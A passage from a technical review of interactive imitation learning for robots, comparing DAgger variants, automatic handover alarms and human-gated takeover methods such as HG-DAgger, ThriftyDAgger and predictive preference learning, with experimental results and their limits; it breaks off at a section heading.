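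Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object at least 10 cm away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one policy and labelled 40 learner rollouts, in two rounds of 20, to train another. They labelled each rollout by watching a half-speed video and indicating the right movement with a mouse. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, compared with about 40% for those trained partly on labelled rollouts.

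To find out why, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to control the arm again and then label videos of their own demonstrations. The correlation between the labels and the students' original commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out, so the labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in the rotation commands and 5% in the in-and-out commands.

Laskey explains that a person controlling a robot keeps adjusting to what it does. If they push an object too gently, they see it stay put and push harder. A person labelling a video gets no such feedback, so they may choose the right direction but the wrong amount of force.

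The learner's rollouts were also harder to learn from. They often put the arm in places that a competent policy would never visit, where it had to back up or change direction quickly. Policies trained on them made larger errors on held-out labels. For the in-and-out movement, the error was 3.4 mm compared with 2.1 mm. The more complicated recoveries or the inconsistent labels could explain this, but the study does not separate the two. It also tested only one labelling method and two rounds of rollouts. The results are a good reason to distrust labels from spectators, but a person who took control in the same states might have given better ones.

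Programs can also give poor labels. In a racing simulation by Qiu and colleagues, the supervisor steered towards the nearest point on a planned route. This worked well near the route, but the supervisor became too aggressive when the learner strayed from it. DAgger produced a worse policy than behaviour cloning did.

### When learner rollouts teach the wrong thing

The same 2016 study included the grid-world experiments in which deep decision trees removed the advantage of learner rollouts. Laskey and colleagues got the same result when they replaced some labels with random ones, though both methods then needed more data. More data averages out random errors, but it does not correct for a person who consistently labels too weakly.

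The study also includes an example in which DAgger never finds the better policy. A robot makes three left-or-right choices, and the learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The supervisor goes left first, but one time in four the robot slips onto the right-hand branch, where the correct labels for the other two choices are both "right". If the robot slips in the only initial demonstration, two of the three labels are "right", so the learner adopts "always right". Each rollout goes down the right-hand branch and produces the same labels, so the policy never changes. "Always left" would make half as many mistakes on average, and with further demonstrations the learner would eventually switch to it, because most demonstrations go left throughout.

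DAgger gets stuck 25% of the time with one initial demonstration and 0.4% of the time with four. Its guarantee still holds when it gets stuck, because the guarantee compares policies only on the states the learner visited. A learner that could choose differently at each point would not get stuck, so the result is more a warning about very simple policies and unlucky starts than a general case against learner rollouts.

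### Guessing mistakes instead of observing them

Laskey's analysis treats disturbed demonstrations and learner rollouts as two ways to predict where the finished policy will go. This partly answers the objection that disturbed demonstrations include only the mistakes someone expected, while rollouts show the mistakes the learner actually makes. DAgger's rollouts show the current policy's mistakes, which retraining may replace with others. If the finished policy steers within about 1 degree of the supervisor but policies still change by 3 degrees between rounds, the supervisor's runs are the better guide. If the learner can never match the supervisor closely, its own recent rollouts are better. DART also bases its disturbances on the learner's errors, which it measures on the supervisor's states.

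Random noise is a weak substitute for a learner's errors, which often persist in one direction. If noise moves a car 1 cm to the left or right at random at each step and nobody corrects it, the car is typically about 10 cm off course after 100 steps. A policy that errs 1 cm to the right at every step takes it a metre off course. SAFE-GIL's disturbances do keep pushing in one direction, but only towards dangers that the engineer has listed.

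Engineers can't tell from held-back demonstrations whether the policy works, so they must eventually let it control the robot. They must also do this each time they compare noise levels on hardware. Keeping the supervisor in control during data collection postpones these runs and may make them safer, but they can still fail. The cloned quadrotor policy failed 9 of 12 real flights during testing.

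### Larger datasets and more capable policies

Better models and more data should weaken the case for learner rollouts. Laskey and colleagues expect that even injected noise won't help once the learner can copy the supervisor perfectly and has enough data, but they doubt that practical projects reach that point. Recent results support their doubt. In the 2026 study of retrieving objects from clutter, DAgger still did better than training on the teacher's own runs, with about 26,000 labels each. Xue and colleagues also relied on learner rollouts to correct their humanoid's errors.

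In both cases, the supervisor was a program working in simulation. The results show that learner rollouts can still add useful states at this scale, but neither experiment tested whether a human labelling those rollouts would do better than one giving disturbed demonstrations on a real robot.

The two approaches can also work together. When Ciftci and colleagues added SAFE-GIL's disturbances to the supervisor's runs within DAgger, the policy was safer than with DAgger alone and did the task better than with SAFE-GIL alone. But the learner still had to control the robot for part of the data collection, so the combination has the risk that disturbed demonstrations alone avoid.

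## The case for an automatic alarm that hands over control

An automatic gate tries to combine the advantages of learner rollouts and supervisor control. At each step, it compares a computed signal with a threshold:

execute the learner's action if signal(s) ≤ threshold, and the supervisor's action otherwise.

An automatic alarm lets the learner reach states that the demonstrations lack, and it hands control to the supervisor based on where the robot is, which DAgger's coin toss ignores. If the computer can calculate the alarm signal by itself, nobody has to watch the robot all the time, so one person can look after several robots. Most of these alarms calculate the signal from distance or loss, which SHIV uses only to request labels. The case for these alarms therefore depends on how reliably the signal rises before something goes wrong.

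### A second model that predicts disagreement

Zhang and Cho, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, base SafeDAgger's gate on loss. The discrepancy at a state s is

ε(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²,

where π(s) is the learner's action and π*(s) the supervisor's. SafeDAgger counts the state as safe if ε(s) is at most a threshold τ. Computing ε(s) requires the supervisor's action, so a second neural network predicts from the camera image whether the discrepancy will exceed τ. The method works as follows:

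1. The supervisor drives and supplies two datasets, one for the policy and an additional one for the gate.
2. The computer trains the policy, compares its actions with the supervisor's labels, and marks each state as safe or unsafe. The gate network learns to reproduce these marks.
3. During a rollout, the learner drives wherever the gate predicts "safe", and the supervisor drives elsewhere.
4. The computer adds only the states that the gate marked as unsafe, with the supervisor's actions, to the policy's training data. It then retrains both networks.

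Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The supervisor was a program that knew the car's exact position and its distance from other cars. They set τ to 0.0025, which marked about 22% of the initial training examples as unsafe. This threshold corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The policy also controlled the brake, but the discrepancy ε did not include braking, so it would be zero if the learner drove straight at a stopped car while the supervisor would have braked without turning.

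With the gate active, even the policy trained only on demonstrations drove the test laps perfectly. The supervisor was in control 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without the gate. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples per round, and it needed up to 39 times as many labels to obtain them.

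Zhang and Cho measured safety as damage per lap, which rose whenever the car bumped into another. They plotted it for test laps after each round but didn't report damage during data collection. The gate worked the same way in testing and data collection, so the clean test laps suggest that it also protected the car while it gathered data. The results don't show how well the gate would work with a human supervisor, because the supervisor here was a program that could take over instantly.

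SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises gradually until the gate never intervenes, similar to how β has to fall to zero in DAgger. In the experiment, a fixed τ was enough, and the gate handed control to the supervisor less often as the policy improved.

### When examples of disagreement run out

Training the gate requires examples in which the policy's action differs from the supervisor's, but training the policy makes those examples rarer. Suppose the first policy differs from the supervisor at 2,000 of 10,000 training states. After several rounds, a large network might differ at only 50. A gate that labeled every state "safe" would then be right 99.5% of the time on this dataset, even if the policy still failed in states outside it.

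The additional dataset for the gate is a partial solution. The policy does not train on it, so the policy's errors there better reflect how it handles new images. But the supervisor drove during collection, so the dataset contains few of the states that the learner reaches after a mistake. Those states enter the policy's training data in later rounds, and the policy learns to fit them. The gate therefore has few examples of the mistakes it most needs to recognise.

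An engineer could reserve some of each round's labelled states for the gate, which would leave less training data for the policy. The reserved states would still come from an earlier policy's rollouts, and the next policy may fail in different states.

### Doubt among several predictions

Distance from the training data can also trigger the alarm. A computer can estimate this distance by obtaining several predictions from the learner and checking whether they agree. The predictions tend to agree near the training data, where the labels constrain them, and to differ elsewhere.

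DropoutDAgger obtains these predictions from one network by switching off a different random set of its units each time. For N predictions, Menda and colleagues calculate

p̂ = (number of predictions within a distance τ of the supervisor's action) / N.

If p̂ is at least a chosen value p, the robot executes the average of the predictions. Otherwise, it executes the supervisor's action.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, instead train several networks and measure doubt as the variance of their predictions. For M networks whose actions a₁ to a_M have the average ā,

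doubt(s) = (1/M) Σ ‖aₘ − ā‖².

The learner acts only if the doubt is at most a threshold χ and the discrepancy ‖ā − π*(s)‖² is at most τ.

In the invented example below, the supervisor would steer 4 degrees left. DropoutDAgger requires 60% of the predictions to be within 2 degrees of that angle. The limits are 4 for the squared discrepancy and 2 for the doubt.

| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state | Shared mistake |
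|---|---|---|---|
| Five predictions, in degrees left | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | −4, 0, 3, 8, 8 | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| Squared discrepancy of the average | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Doubt | 0.4 | 21.6 | 0.4 |
| Share within 2 degrees of the supervisor | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Who acts, by discrepancy alone | Learner | Learner | Supervisor |
| Who acts, by doubt alone | Learner | Supervisor | Learner |
| Who acts in DropoutDAgger | Learner | Supervisor | Supervisor |
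| Who acts in EnsembleDAgger | Learner | Supervisor | Supervisor |

In the unfamiliar state, the average of the networks' outputs is close to the right answer only by luck. In the third state, the networks all make the same mistake, so an alarm based only on disagreement between them misses it.

Menda and colleagues compared the doubt and discrepancy rules when they used EnsembleDAgger to balance a simulated pendulum. They set each rule to give the learner control over the same share of all possible states. Under the doubt rule, these states lay around the labelled ones, while under the discrepancy rule they were scattered, often in dangerous regions where the learner and supervisor happened to agree.

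Tests on a simulated running robot used five thresholds for each rule, and each test was repeated 100 times. For the same loss of performance during data collection, the doubt rule produced a better policy than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules always improved performance during data collection, but it produced a slightly better policy than the doubt rule alone at only one setting. The tests had no strict definition of safety, so the results don't show whether combining the rules prevented falls.

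DropoutDAgger's tests were also simulated. On the running robot, it scored about as well as the supervisor while collecting data, even when Menda and colleagues added noise to the learner's observations. The noise made ordinary DAgger and the discrepancy rule perform worse. In another test, a car had to leave a room 100 m across through a 20 m exit, using noisy distance readings. DropoutDAgger and the discrepancy rule both performed about as well as the supervisor during data collection, but DropoutDAgger's policy learned better.

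Using doubt as a safety signal assumes that supervisors normally avoid danger, so dangerous states are unfamiliar to the robot. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have "bottleneck" states, where the supervisor must often pass close to danger. Doubt may be low in these states because the training data contain many examples of them.

EnsembleDAgger also relies on the supervisor mostly having one preferred action in each situation, which can be a problem with newer policies. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so it can learn to turn either left or right at a fork. Its repeated predictions would then have a high variance even though either turn was safe, and a simple doubt gate would give a false alarm. For vision-language-action policies, which produce robot commands from images and written instructions, an ensemble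 would often be impractical because the models are already large, and training and running five copies takes about five times the computation.

### Fewer and longer takeovers

A gate that makes a new decision at every step can switch control back and forth. SafeDAgger ends a takeover as soon as its second network predicts that the learner can match the supervisor again, even if the robot has barely recovered. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away, much as a thermostat avoids rapid switching by turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. While the supervisor is acting, the computer can compare the supervisor's actions with the learner's and use the true discrepancy to decide when to return control.

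They measure the supervisor's burden as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of supervisor actions),

where L is the time needed for one switch, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burden is 120 in the first case and 40 in the second.

On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Longer takeovers may also reduce the instability that rapid switching can cause, though Hoque and colleagues did not test this.

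Like DART, LazyDAgger adds random noise to the supervisor's commands, but only during takeovers, just after the alarm has flagged a state where the learner is likely to err. If that state is also close to physical danger, the noise makes it harder for the supervisor to bring the robot to safety.

In the hardware test, a YuMi robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners and fold it, while a person supplied corrections through a point-and-click interface. The test involved no noise and no further training. The robot completed 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger's gate, 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's gate and none without help. LazyDAgger switched control 21 times across its trials, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger, but used 43 supervisor actions to SafeDAgger's 34.

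In both of LazyDAgger's failed trials, the gate did not hand over control even though the learner's action was far from the supervisor's. The same fault caused three of SafeDAgger's eight failures. Both methods use the same rule to start a takeover, so making takeovers longer cannot correct a missed alarm.

### Adding the chance of success

A large discrepancy is often harmless when a gripper is moving through open space, but a small one can matter when it is grasping an object or bringing a fork to a person's mouth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine doubt with an estimate of whether the learner will complete the task. Let k be the number of steps until the robot reaches its goal. A neural network estimates

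Q(s, a) = the expected value of γᵏ,

where γ is slightly below 1 and a run that never reaches the goal counts as 0. The risk is 1 − Q. The network learns that Q is 1 at the goal and, elsewhere, γ times its value at the next state.

Because of γ, the risk also rises with the distance to the goal. If γ is 0.99, a robot that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a risk of 0.39, while a robot with a 70% chance of succeeding on the next step and no chance after that has a risk of 0.31. The measure also treats all failures alike, whether the robot drops a part or breaks it. Hoque and colleagues argue that the estimate only has to be accurate enough to separate risky states from the rest.

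ThriftyDAgger's alarm goes off if either doubt or risk is too high. The supervisor then keeps control until both the true discrepancy and the risk fall below stricter limits. Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to place a ring over a peg. The table includes HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to take over. The numbers of takeovers and supervisor actions are averages over successful training episodes.

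| Method | Takeovers per episode | Supervisor actions per episode | Success without help | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without doubt | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
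| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

The last column better shows how well each alarm works. LazyDAgger's policy succeeded in 48% of trials without help and only 55% with help available, so its alarm must have missed many failures. With ThriftyDAgger's alarm, all 20 trials succeeded. ThriftyDAgger's better policy may be partly due to its larger amount of supervisor data, but the version that did not use doubt received nearly as much data and its policy did no better than LazyDAgger's.

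In the test with three simulated robots and a memory game, the participants' robots completed an average of 9.2 insertions with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger also interrupted people less often than SafeDAgger, with 7.9 takeovers compared with 22.1. When several robots needed help at once, they waited their turn.

Hoque and colleagues then trained a policy on a real da Vinci surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps with the gate active, the policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials without help and in all 15 with help. Behaviour cloning failed every time. This is direct evidence that an automatic gate can work during training on hardware, but they don't report how often the robot hit or damaged anything, and the task put little at risk.

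### Choosing a threshold

Any of these gates can fail if its threshold is so low that the supervisor does nearly all the work, or so high that the alarm stays silent. Menda and colleagues chose DropoutDAgger's settings by trying several combinations in simulation. Doing the same on a real robot would mean testing gates that might not work. They offered no method for choosing EnsembleDAgger's thresholds, though Kelly and colleagues later derived a doubt threshold from human takeovers.

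ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds according to how much help people can give. With a budget of 1%, it sets the doubt threshold so that 1% of the states the learner has visited exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. In the ring task, doubt triggered takeovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, both close to the 1% budget.

A budget for human time does not limit danger, because it sets the alarm's threshold without regard to how many states are dangerous. Suppose the learner has visited 10,000 states, of which 400 were dangerous. With a budget of 1%, each of the two tests flags 100 states, so together they flag at most 200 and miss at least half of the dangerous ones. An early takeover might keep the robot out of several of the missed states.

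Conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating thresholds, gives a clearer guarantee. An engineer could record the highest value of the alarm signal in each of 99 successful runs and use the 90th lowest of these values as the threshold. If another successful run comes from the same distribution, the chance that it triggers a false alarm is at most 10%. But this doesn't limit the share of failures that the alarm misses, which would require calibration on failed runs. The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same, whereas each round of training changes the policy and the states it visits.

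Physical limits are easier to interpret. *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (Pua and Khadiv, 2024) used them to train a simulated four-legged robot. A planning program took over for at least two seconds if the robot's centre of mass dropped below 15 cm, its body tilted by more than 25 degrees, or a joint left its permitted range. The failure rate of the data-collection runs exceeded 5% only in the first of ten rounds, and the planner was in control about 10% of the time. With a version of DAgger that halved β each round, the failure rate stayed above 5% after the second round.

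The gated runs were also twice as long, but Pua and Khadiv counted failures differently for the two methods. A DAgger run failed if the robot fell under the learner's control or the planner could not find a stable motion. A gated run failed only in the second case, so a fall did not count if the planner recovered from it. The alarm also responds only after the body has left its safe range. Pua and Khadiv suggest adding a network that predicts failures so the planner can take over earlier.

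### When the supervisor is not ready

An alarm is useful only if the supervisor can act in time. In the earlier lane example, the car can recover if the supervisor is steering 0.7 seconds after the gust, but by 0.8 seconds it can't. Even if the alarm sounds immediately, a person who first has to put down other work and look at the road will be too late.

LazyDAgger treats this delay as a burden on the person and assumes that the robot can pause during the handover. That is reasonable for a robot arm above cloth, but a moving car or a humanoid mid-step cannot simply stop and wait. The robots in the memory-game study could wait, so the study measured how well the alarms used people's time but not whether help arrived before an accident.

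Zhang and Cho also trained a version of SafeDAgger's gate to predict the discrepancy one second ahead, and reported similar results. An early warning can help with a bend or an obstacle already in the camera's view, but not with a gust of wind.

DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger compare the learner's action with the supervisor's at every step. A program can easily supply the supervisor's actions, but a person would have to steer continuously. The gate would then not reduce the attention required of that person, and the labels could suffer as they do when DAgger mixes control at random. A gate based only on the learner's doubt doesn't require continuous steering, but it misses mistakes that all the networks share.

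### Agents that learn when to help

Some newer systems pass most takeovers to other programs and keep a person as a backup. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on a real robot arm. The learner uses reinforcement learning, so this is not strictly imitation learning, but the system must make the same decision about who acts. An intervention agent chooses among the learner, a controller that returns the arm to the path of a successful demonstration, and a scripted program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects.

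The agent chooses the controller with the highest estimated long-term value. After each stretch of control, it receives

task reward − cost of calling for help − cost of the time taken.

It can therefore learn to use less help as the policy improves, without a fixed threshold for uncertainty or discrepancy. The formula has no separate penalty for collisions, and a person can still override any controller.

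If automated help works well, the agent might never give the learner another chance, so the system regularly reserves a period in which the learner acts without that help. If the arm makes enough progress and stays close to the demonstrated path several times in a row, later periods become longer. Large deviations and safety failures make them shorter. The person's override matters most during these periods because the automated protection is deliberately off.

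Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of trials, compared with 83.67% for the best earlier methods. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 18.84% for UniIntervene. UniIntervene is an earlier version whose gate detects a sustained fall in the estimated value and does not change during training. On a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as its success rate rose from zero to 88.33%.

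Although the human share was low, automated and human interventions together took up 56.04% of training steps. The remaining human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the learner could enter unsafe states. Lin and colleagues don't report how many collisions occurred. Gao and colleagues warn that reducing interventions can save money but undermine safety if the robot doesn't get help it needs.

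The system also needs a capable substitute for the supervisor. When Lin and colleagues removed the scripted program, the policy's success rate fell to zero on both tasks in that test. An engineer must therefore be able to program part of the solution by hand, which imitation learning is often meant to avoid.

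## The case for a human who takes over

An automatic alarm responds only to what its signal measures. A driver who sees a child running along the pavement towards the road can brake even if the camera image resembles the learner's training images and its past errors in such scenes were small. People judge danger using knowledge of the world that the training set may not contain. In Hoque and colleagues' ring-and-peg test, a person deciding when to take over did better than SafeDAgger's and LazyDAgger's alarms, though no better than ThriftyDAgger's.

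The other argument is that people give worse labels when they can't feel how the robot responds. Kelly and colleagues therefore designed HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) to give the supervisor long stretches of uninterrupted control.

### How HG-DAgger works

For the car, HG-DAgger goes as follows:

1. The supervisor drives, and the computer trains a first policy by behaviour cloning.
2. The learner drives while the supervisor watches.
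3. When the supervisor judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, they take control. The learner's actions then have no effect.
4. The supervisor steers the car back to safety. The computer stores the states and the supervisor's actions from this stretch only.
5. The supervisor hands control back, and the rollout continues.
6. After several rollouts, the computer adds the new data to the old and retrains the policy. Steps 2 to 6 then repeat.

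Kelly and colleagues write P for the set of states that the supervisor considers safe. The gate g(x) is 0 if the state x is in P and 1 otherwise, so that

executed action = g(x) × supervisor's action at x + (1 − g(x)) × learner's action at o.

Here o is the part of the state that the learner's sensors measure. The supervisor responds to x, which includes everything they can see, hear and feel. Nobody has to write down P, which helps when engineers cannot define danger in advance, but it also means two supervisors may have different sets in mind.

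In the formula, control passes to the human as soon as the car leaves P, but a real person has to notice the problem, decide to act and move their hands while the car keeps moving.

### A real car among virtual obstacles

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on an MG car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. The vehicles stood about 30 m apart, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy received the car's position, heading and speed, along with its distances to the lane edges and to the next obstacle in each lane. It controlled steering and speed.

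The road and the stationary vehicles existed only in software, so hitting a vehicle damaged nothing. The supervisor could see them on a display and used an extra steering wheel and pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the learner, and pressing a button gave it back. A separate safety driver monitored the car throughout training and testing.

After training, each finished policy drove through the same five obstacle layouts. The table covers the first 5,000 samples from each.

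| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The distribution of the HG-DAgger policy's steering angles was also 21.1% closer to the human driver's on the measure Kelly and colleagues used. But they caution that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance, and they present the result mainly as a reason for more tests on real vehicles.

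Their caution is justified. The published rates imply that the DAgger policy drove about 980 m. If HG-DAgger's policy had the same true collision rate and drove that far, it would have had no collisions about 37% of the time. Behaviour cloning's six departures are harder to explain by chance, although several may have happened at one difficult spot. In simulation, where Kelly and colleagues had more data, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either alternative.

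These figures describe finished policies and don't measure how safe the data collection was. Kelly and colleagues don't report how many collisions, road departures or safety-driver interventions occurred during training on the car. Two people, the expert and the safety driver, protected the car, but HG-DAgger itself provides only for the expert.

### Whether a person can act in time

Kelly and colleagues state in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the supervisor cannot quickly identify unsafe situations and react to them. The faster errors grow, the less time the supervisor has. In the lane example, the supervisor has less than 0.8 seconds after the gust, but would have about 3.6 seconds if the offset grew by 5% a step instead of 20%. Someone who needs two seconds to notice the drift and turn the wheel would save the car only at the slower growth rate.

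Kelly and colleagues do not report how long their supervisors took to respond, so it is unclear how much time they had to spare. The task probably allowed for slow responses. A car travelling at 5 m/s, the highest starting speed in one of their simulated tests, takes six seconds to cover the 30 m between obstacles, compared with 1.1 seconds at 100 km/h.

Good equipment can shorten the handover. When Larchenko trained his clothes-folding policy on real robot arms, he used a second pair of arms as the controls. These copied the robot's movements while the policy was acting, so he could grab them in mid-motion without making the robot jump. He switched between modes with a three-pedal foot controller, though none of this equipment helped him notice a mistake sooner.

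The supervisor also has to keep watching when nothing is going wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Expert Intervention Learning* that letting people choose when to intervene reduces the attention required but does not eliminate it. The two-armed robot in Gu and colleagues' study needed human control for only 3.69% of the recorded steps, yet the operator had to be ready during the rest. Because the supervisor must watch just as much as the policy improves, even with fewer corrections to make, the share of steps under human control is a poor measure of how much attention the robot needs.

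*Easy-IIL* warns that a heavy workload may tire the supervisor and lower the quality of the data. On a moving robot, fatigue could also delay takeovers. To measure this, researchers would have to record response times over sessions as long as those in real data collection. Larchenko's 471 real-robot episodes with takeovers total about four hours, assuming the frames were stored at the robot's control rate of 20 Hz.

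The problem is worse when one person watches several robots, and this is also where an automatic alarm has its clearest advantage. If the person looks at four robots in turn for two seconds each, every robot goes unwatched for six seconds at a time. That may be acceptable for slow arms that can at worst drop a towel, but the car in the lane example would have left the road long before the supervisor looked back.

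Supervision can also combine a person with an alarm. Kelly and colleagues describe an older method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, that lets the supervisor step in at any time and has the robot request a demonstration when its confidence is low. They object that these requests bring back the abrupt switching that makes DAgger hard on people. An alarm that only alerted the supervisor and let them decide when to take over would avoid that objection, but it would help only if it sounded early enough.

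### What a takeover teaches

HG-DAgger learns nothing from the steps before a takeover, although the supervisor's decision to let the robot continue is informative. Spencer and colleagues use that information in Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assuming that the supervisor leaves the robot alone as long as it does well enough and takes over as soon as it does not.

EIL learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, where a lower score is better. The policy always chooses the action with the lowest score. Each rollout with a takeover provides three kinds of training data:

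- the early part of the learner's run, which counts as good enough, so Q(s, a) should be at most a threshold B
- the last steps before the takeover, which count as bad, so Q(s, a) should be above B
- the supervisor's recovery, in which the supervisor's action should score lower than every alternative

The penalty is max(0, Q − B) for breaking the first condition and max(0, B − Q) for breaking the second. When B = 0, an action with a score of Q = 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3 if it came from the good part of the run and no penalty if it came from the bad part.

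Spencer and colleagues use a counterexample to explain why copying recoveries may not be enough. In terms of the car, suppose the learner drifts to the verge on every lap and the supervisor steers it back each time. The learner can copy the recovery perfectly, with zero loss on the intervention data, and still drift to the verge on the next lap, because those data don't train it to stay away. The argument is weaker against HG-DAgger as Kelly and colleagues used it, because their dataset also contained 10,000 labels from ordinary driving.

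Spencer and colleagues then taught a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn. At each step, the car chose from 64 short manoeuvres, each 15 steps (about 3 m) long. They therefore marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, reasoning that the car had usually been heading for trouble for that long. The table shows how many samples each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions, and how the final policy drove.

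| Method | Samples from the supervisor | All samples | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | not achieved with 1,680 | not achieved with 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

EIL steered more smoothly, because HG-DAgger's data was mostly abrupt recoveries. But HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as much driving and kept slightly further from obstacles. On this corner, HG-DAgger was better at limiting how long an unsafe policy was in control. In simulation, EIL needed fewer samples of both kinds.

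EIL's theory also covers a supervisor who can only press a stop button. Each stop marks the preceding steps as bad, and the algorithm can learn from that signal even if the supervisor never demonstrates a recovery. This approach would use rollouts that the dirt-track team discarded. EIL's guarantee has the same limits as DAgger's.

### When to step in, and how consistently

Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily a simulated supervisor intervened. When the supervisor stepped in at the slightest fault, the car didn't reach the varied states it could have learned from, so it needed more help in total. A supervisor that almost never stepped in gave the car too little correction to learn from. An intermediate setting worked best for learning, but it may not be the one that best protects the robot.

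The supervisor's consistency also matters. In a racing game, the simulated supervisor was a neural network that often judged similar-looking states differently. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect an inexperienced person to have a similar effect. So could a supervisor who is tired or watching several robots, because they might take over after a mistake one time and accept the same mistake as good enough another time.

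Larchenko used a simpler rule to train a clothes-folding policy. Human corrections were sampled most often and the learner's ordinary movements less often. Over the last five seconds before a takeover, the sampling weight of the learner's movements fell to zero, so the policy did not train on the moves that had spoiled the fold. Unlike EIL, which teaches the policy to avoid such moves, this rule only stops the policy from copying them.

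Both rules depend on a guess about when the mistake began. If a fold goes wrong eight seconds before the takeover, Larchenko's policy still trains on the first three seconds of the error, though at a low weight. If it goes wrong only one second before it, the rule suppresses four seconds of good movement. Larchenko calls the scheme crude and would have preferred a learned estimate of how good each action was, but he had no time to build one.

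### Intervening before the mistake

Several recent systems show the supervisor what the learner is about to do. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) displays a simulated car's predicted path over the next second, assuming the learner keeps repeating its current action. If the path ends in a crash or leaves the road, the supervisor can take over before the car gets there.

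To make up for the dangerous states that early takeovers leave out of the dataset, Cai and colleagues also train on predicted states that the car never visits. When the supervisor takes over, the computer pairs the supervisor's action a_S with the learner's action a_L. It stores this pair for the current state and for the next L predicted states. Training then minimises

−log σ(β log π(a_S | s) − β log π(a_L | s)),

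where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In this formula, β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference, and has nothing to do with DAgger's mixing probability. The loss falls as the supervisor's action becomes more likely than the learner's. The policy also trains on the supervisor's demonstrations in the ordinary way.

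The supervisor chose a_S for the current state, so it may be wrong for later ones. Steering gently left may be enough now but too little half a second later, when the car would be closer to the obstacle. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's shortfall that reflects this weakness. A larger L covers more of the states the learner would reach but makes the stored actions less accurate. In their driving tests, L = 4 steps worked best.

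The experiments compared the method with others in a driving simulator with heavy traffic, using real people as supervisors. Each method in the table used 10,000 training steps.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps under human control | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | Alarm | 3,800 | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Alarm | 3,200 | 45% |
| EIL | Person | 6,900 | 1% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Person | 4,900 | 46% |
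| Predictive preference learning | Person | 2,900 | 76% |

Proxy Value Propagation trains a scoring function to make takeovers rarer. Two other methods that let a human decide when to take over succeeded in only 11% and 23% of tests, so leaving that decision to a human gave no clear advantage by itself over an alarm. How the algorithm used each takeover seems to have mattered more. In a separate test with a program as the supervisor, removing the training on predicted states cut the success rate from 81% to 42%, even though the supervisor still used the predictions to decide when to step in.

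EIL's poor result shows how much these methods depend on the task. On the small car, its score used a few hand-designed measurements, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the traffic simulator, the policy received 259 sensor values, which may have made the boundary between good and bad much harder to learn.

Of the methods here, predictive preference learning makes the most direct attempt to reduce dangerous states as well as human effort. Cai and colleagues' plots show both the safety cost of training and the rate of takeovers falling as the policy improves. But the work was all in simulation with only five participants, and training took 12 minutes, too short to test fatigue. The preview also refreshes only once a second, so if the car keeps moving while the supervisor looks, the warning can be much shorter than a second. For use outside a simulator, Cai and colleagues propose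 a simple model of the car that assumes all other traffic stands still. This model would miss a pedestrian about to step out.

### A preview on real robot arms

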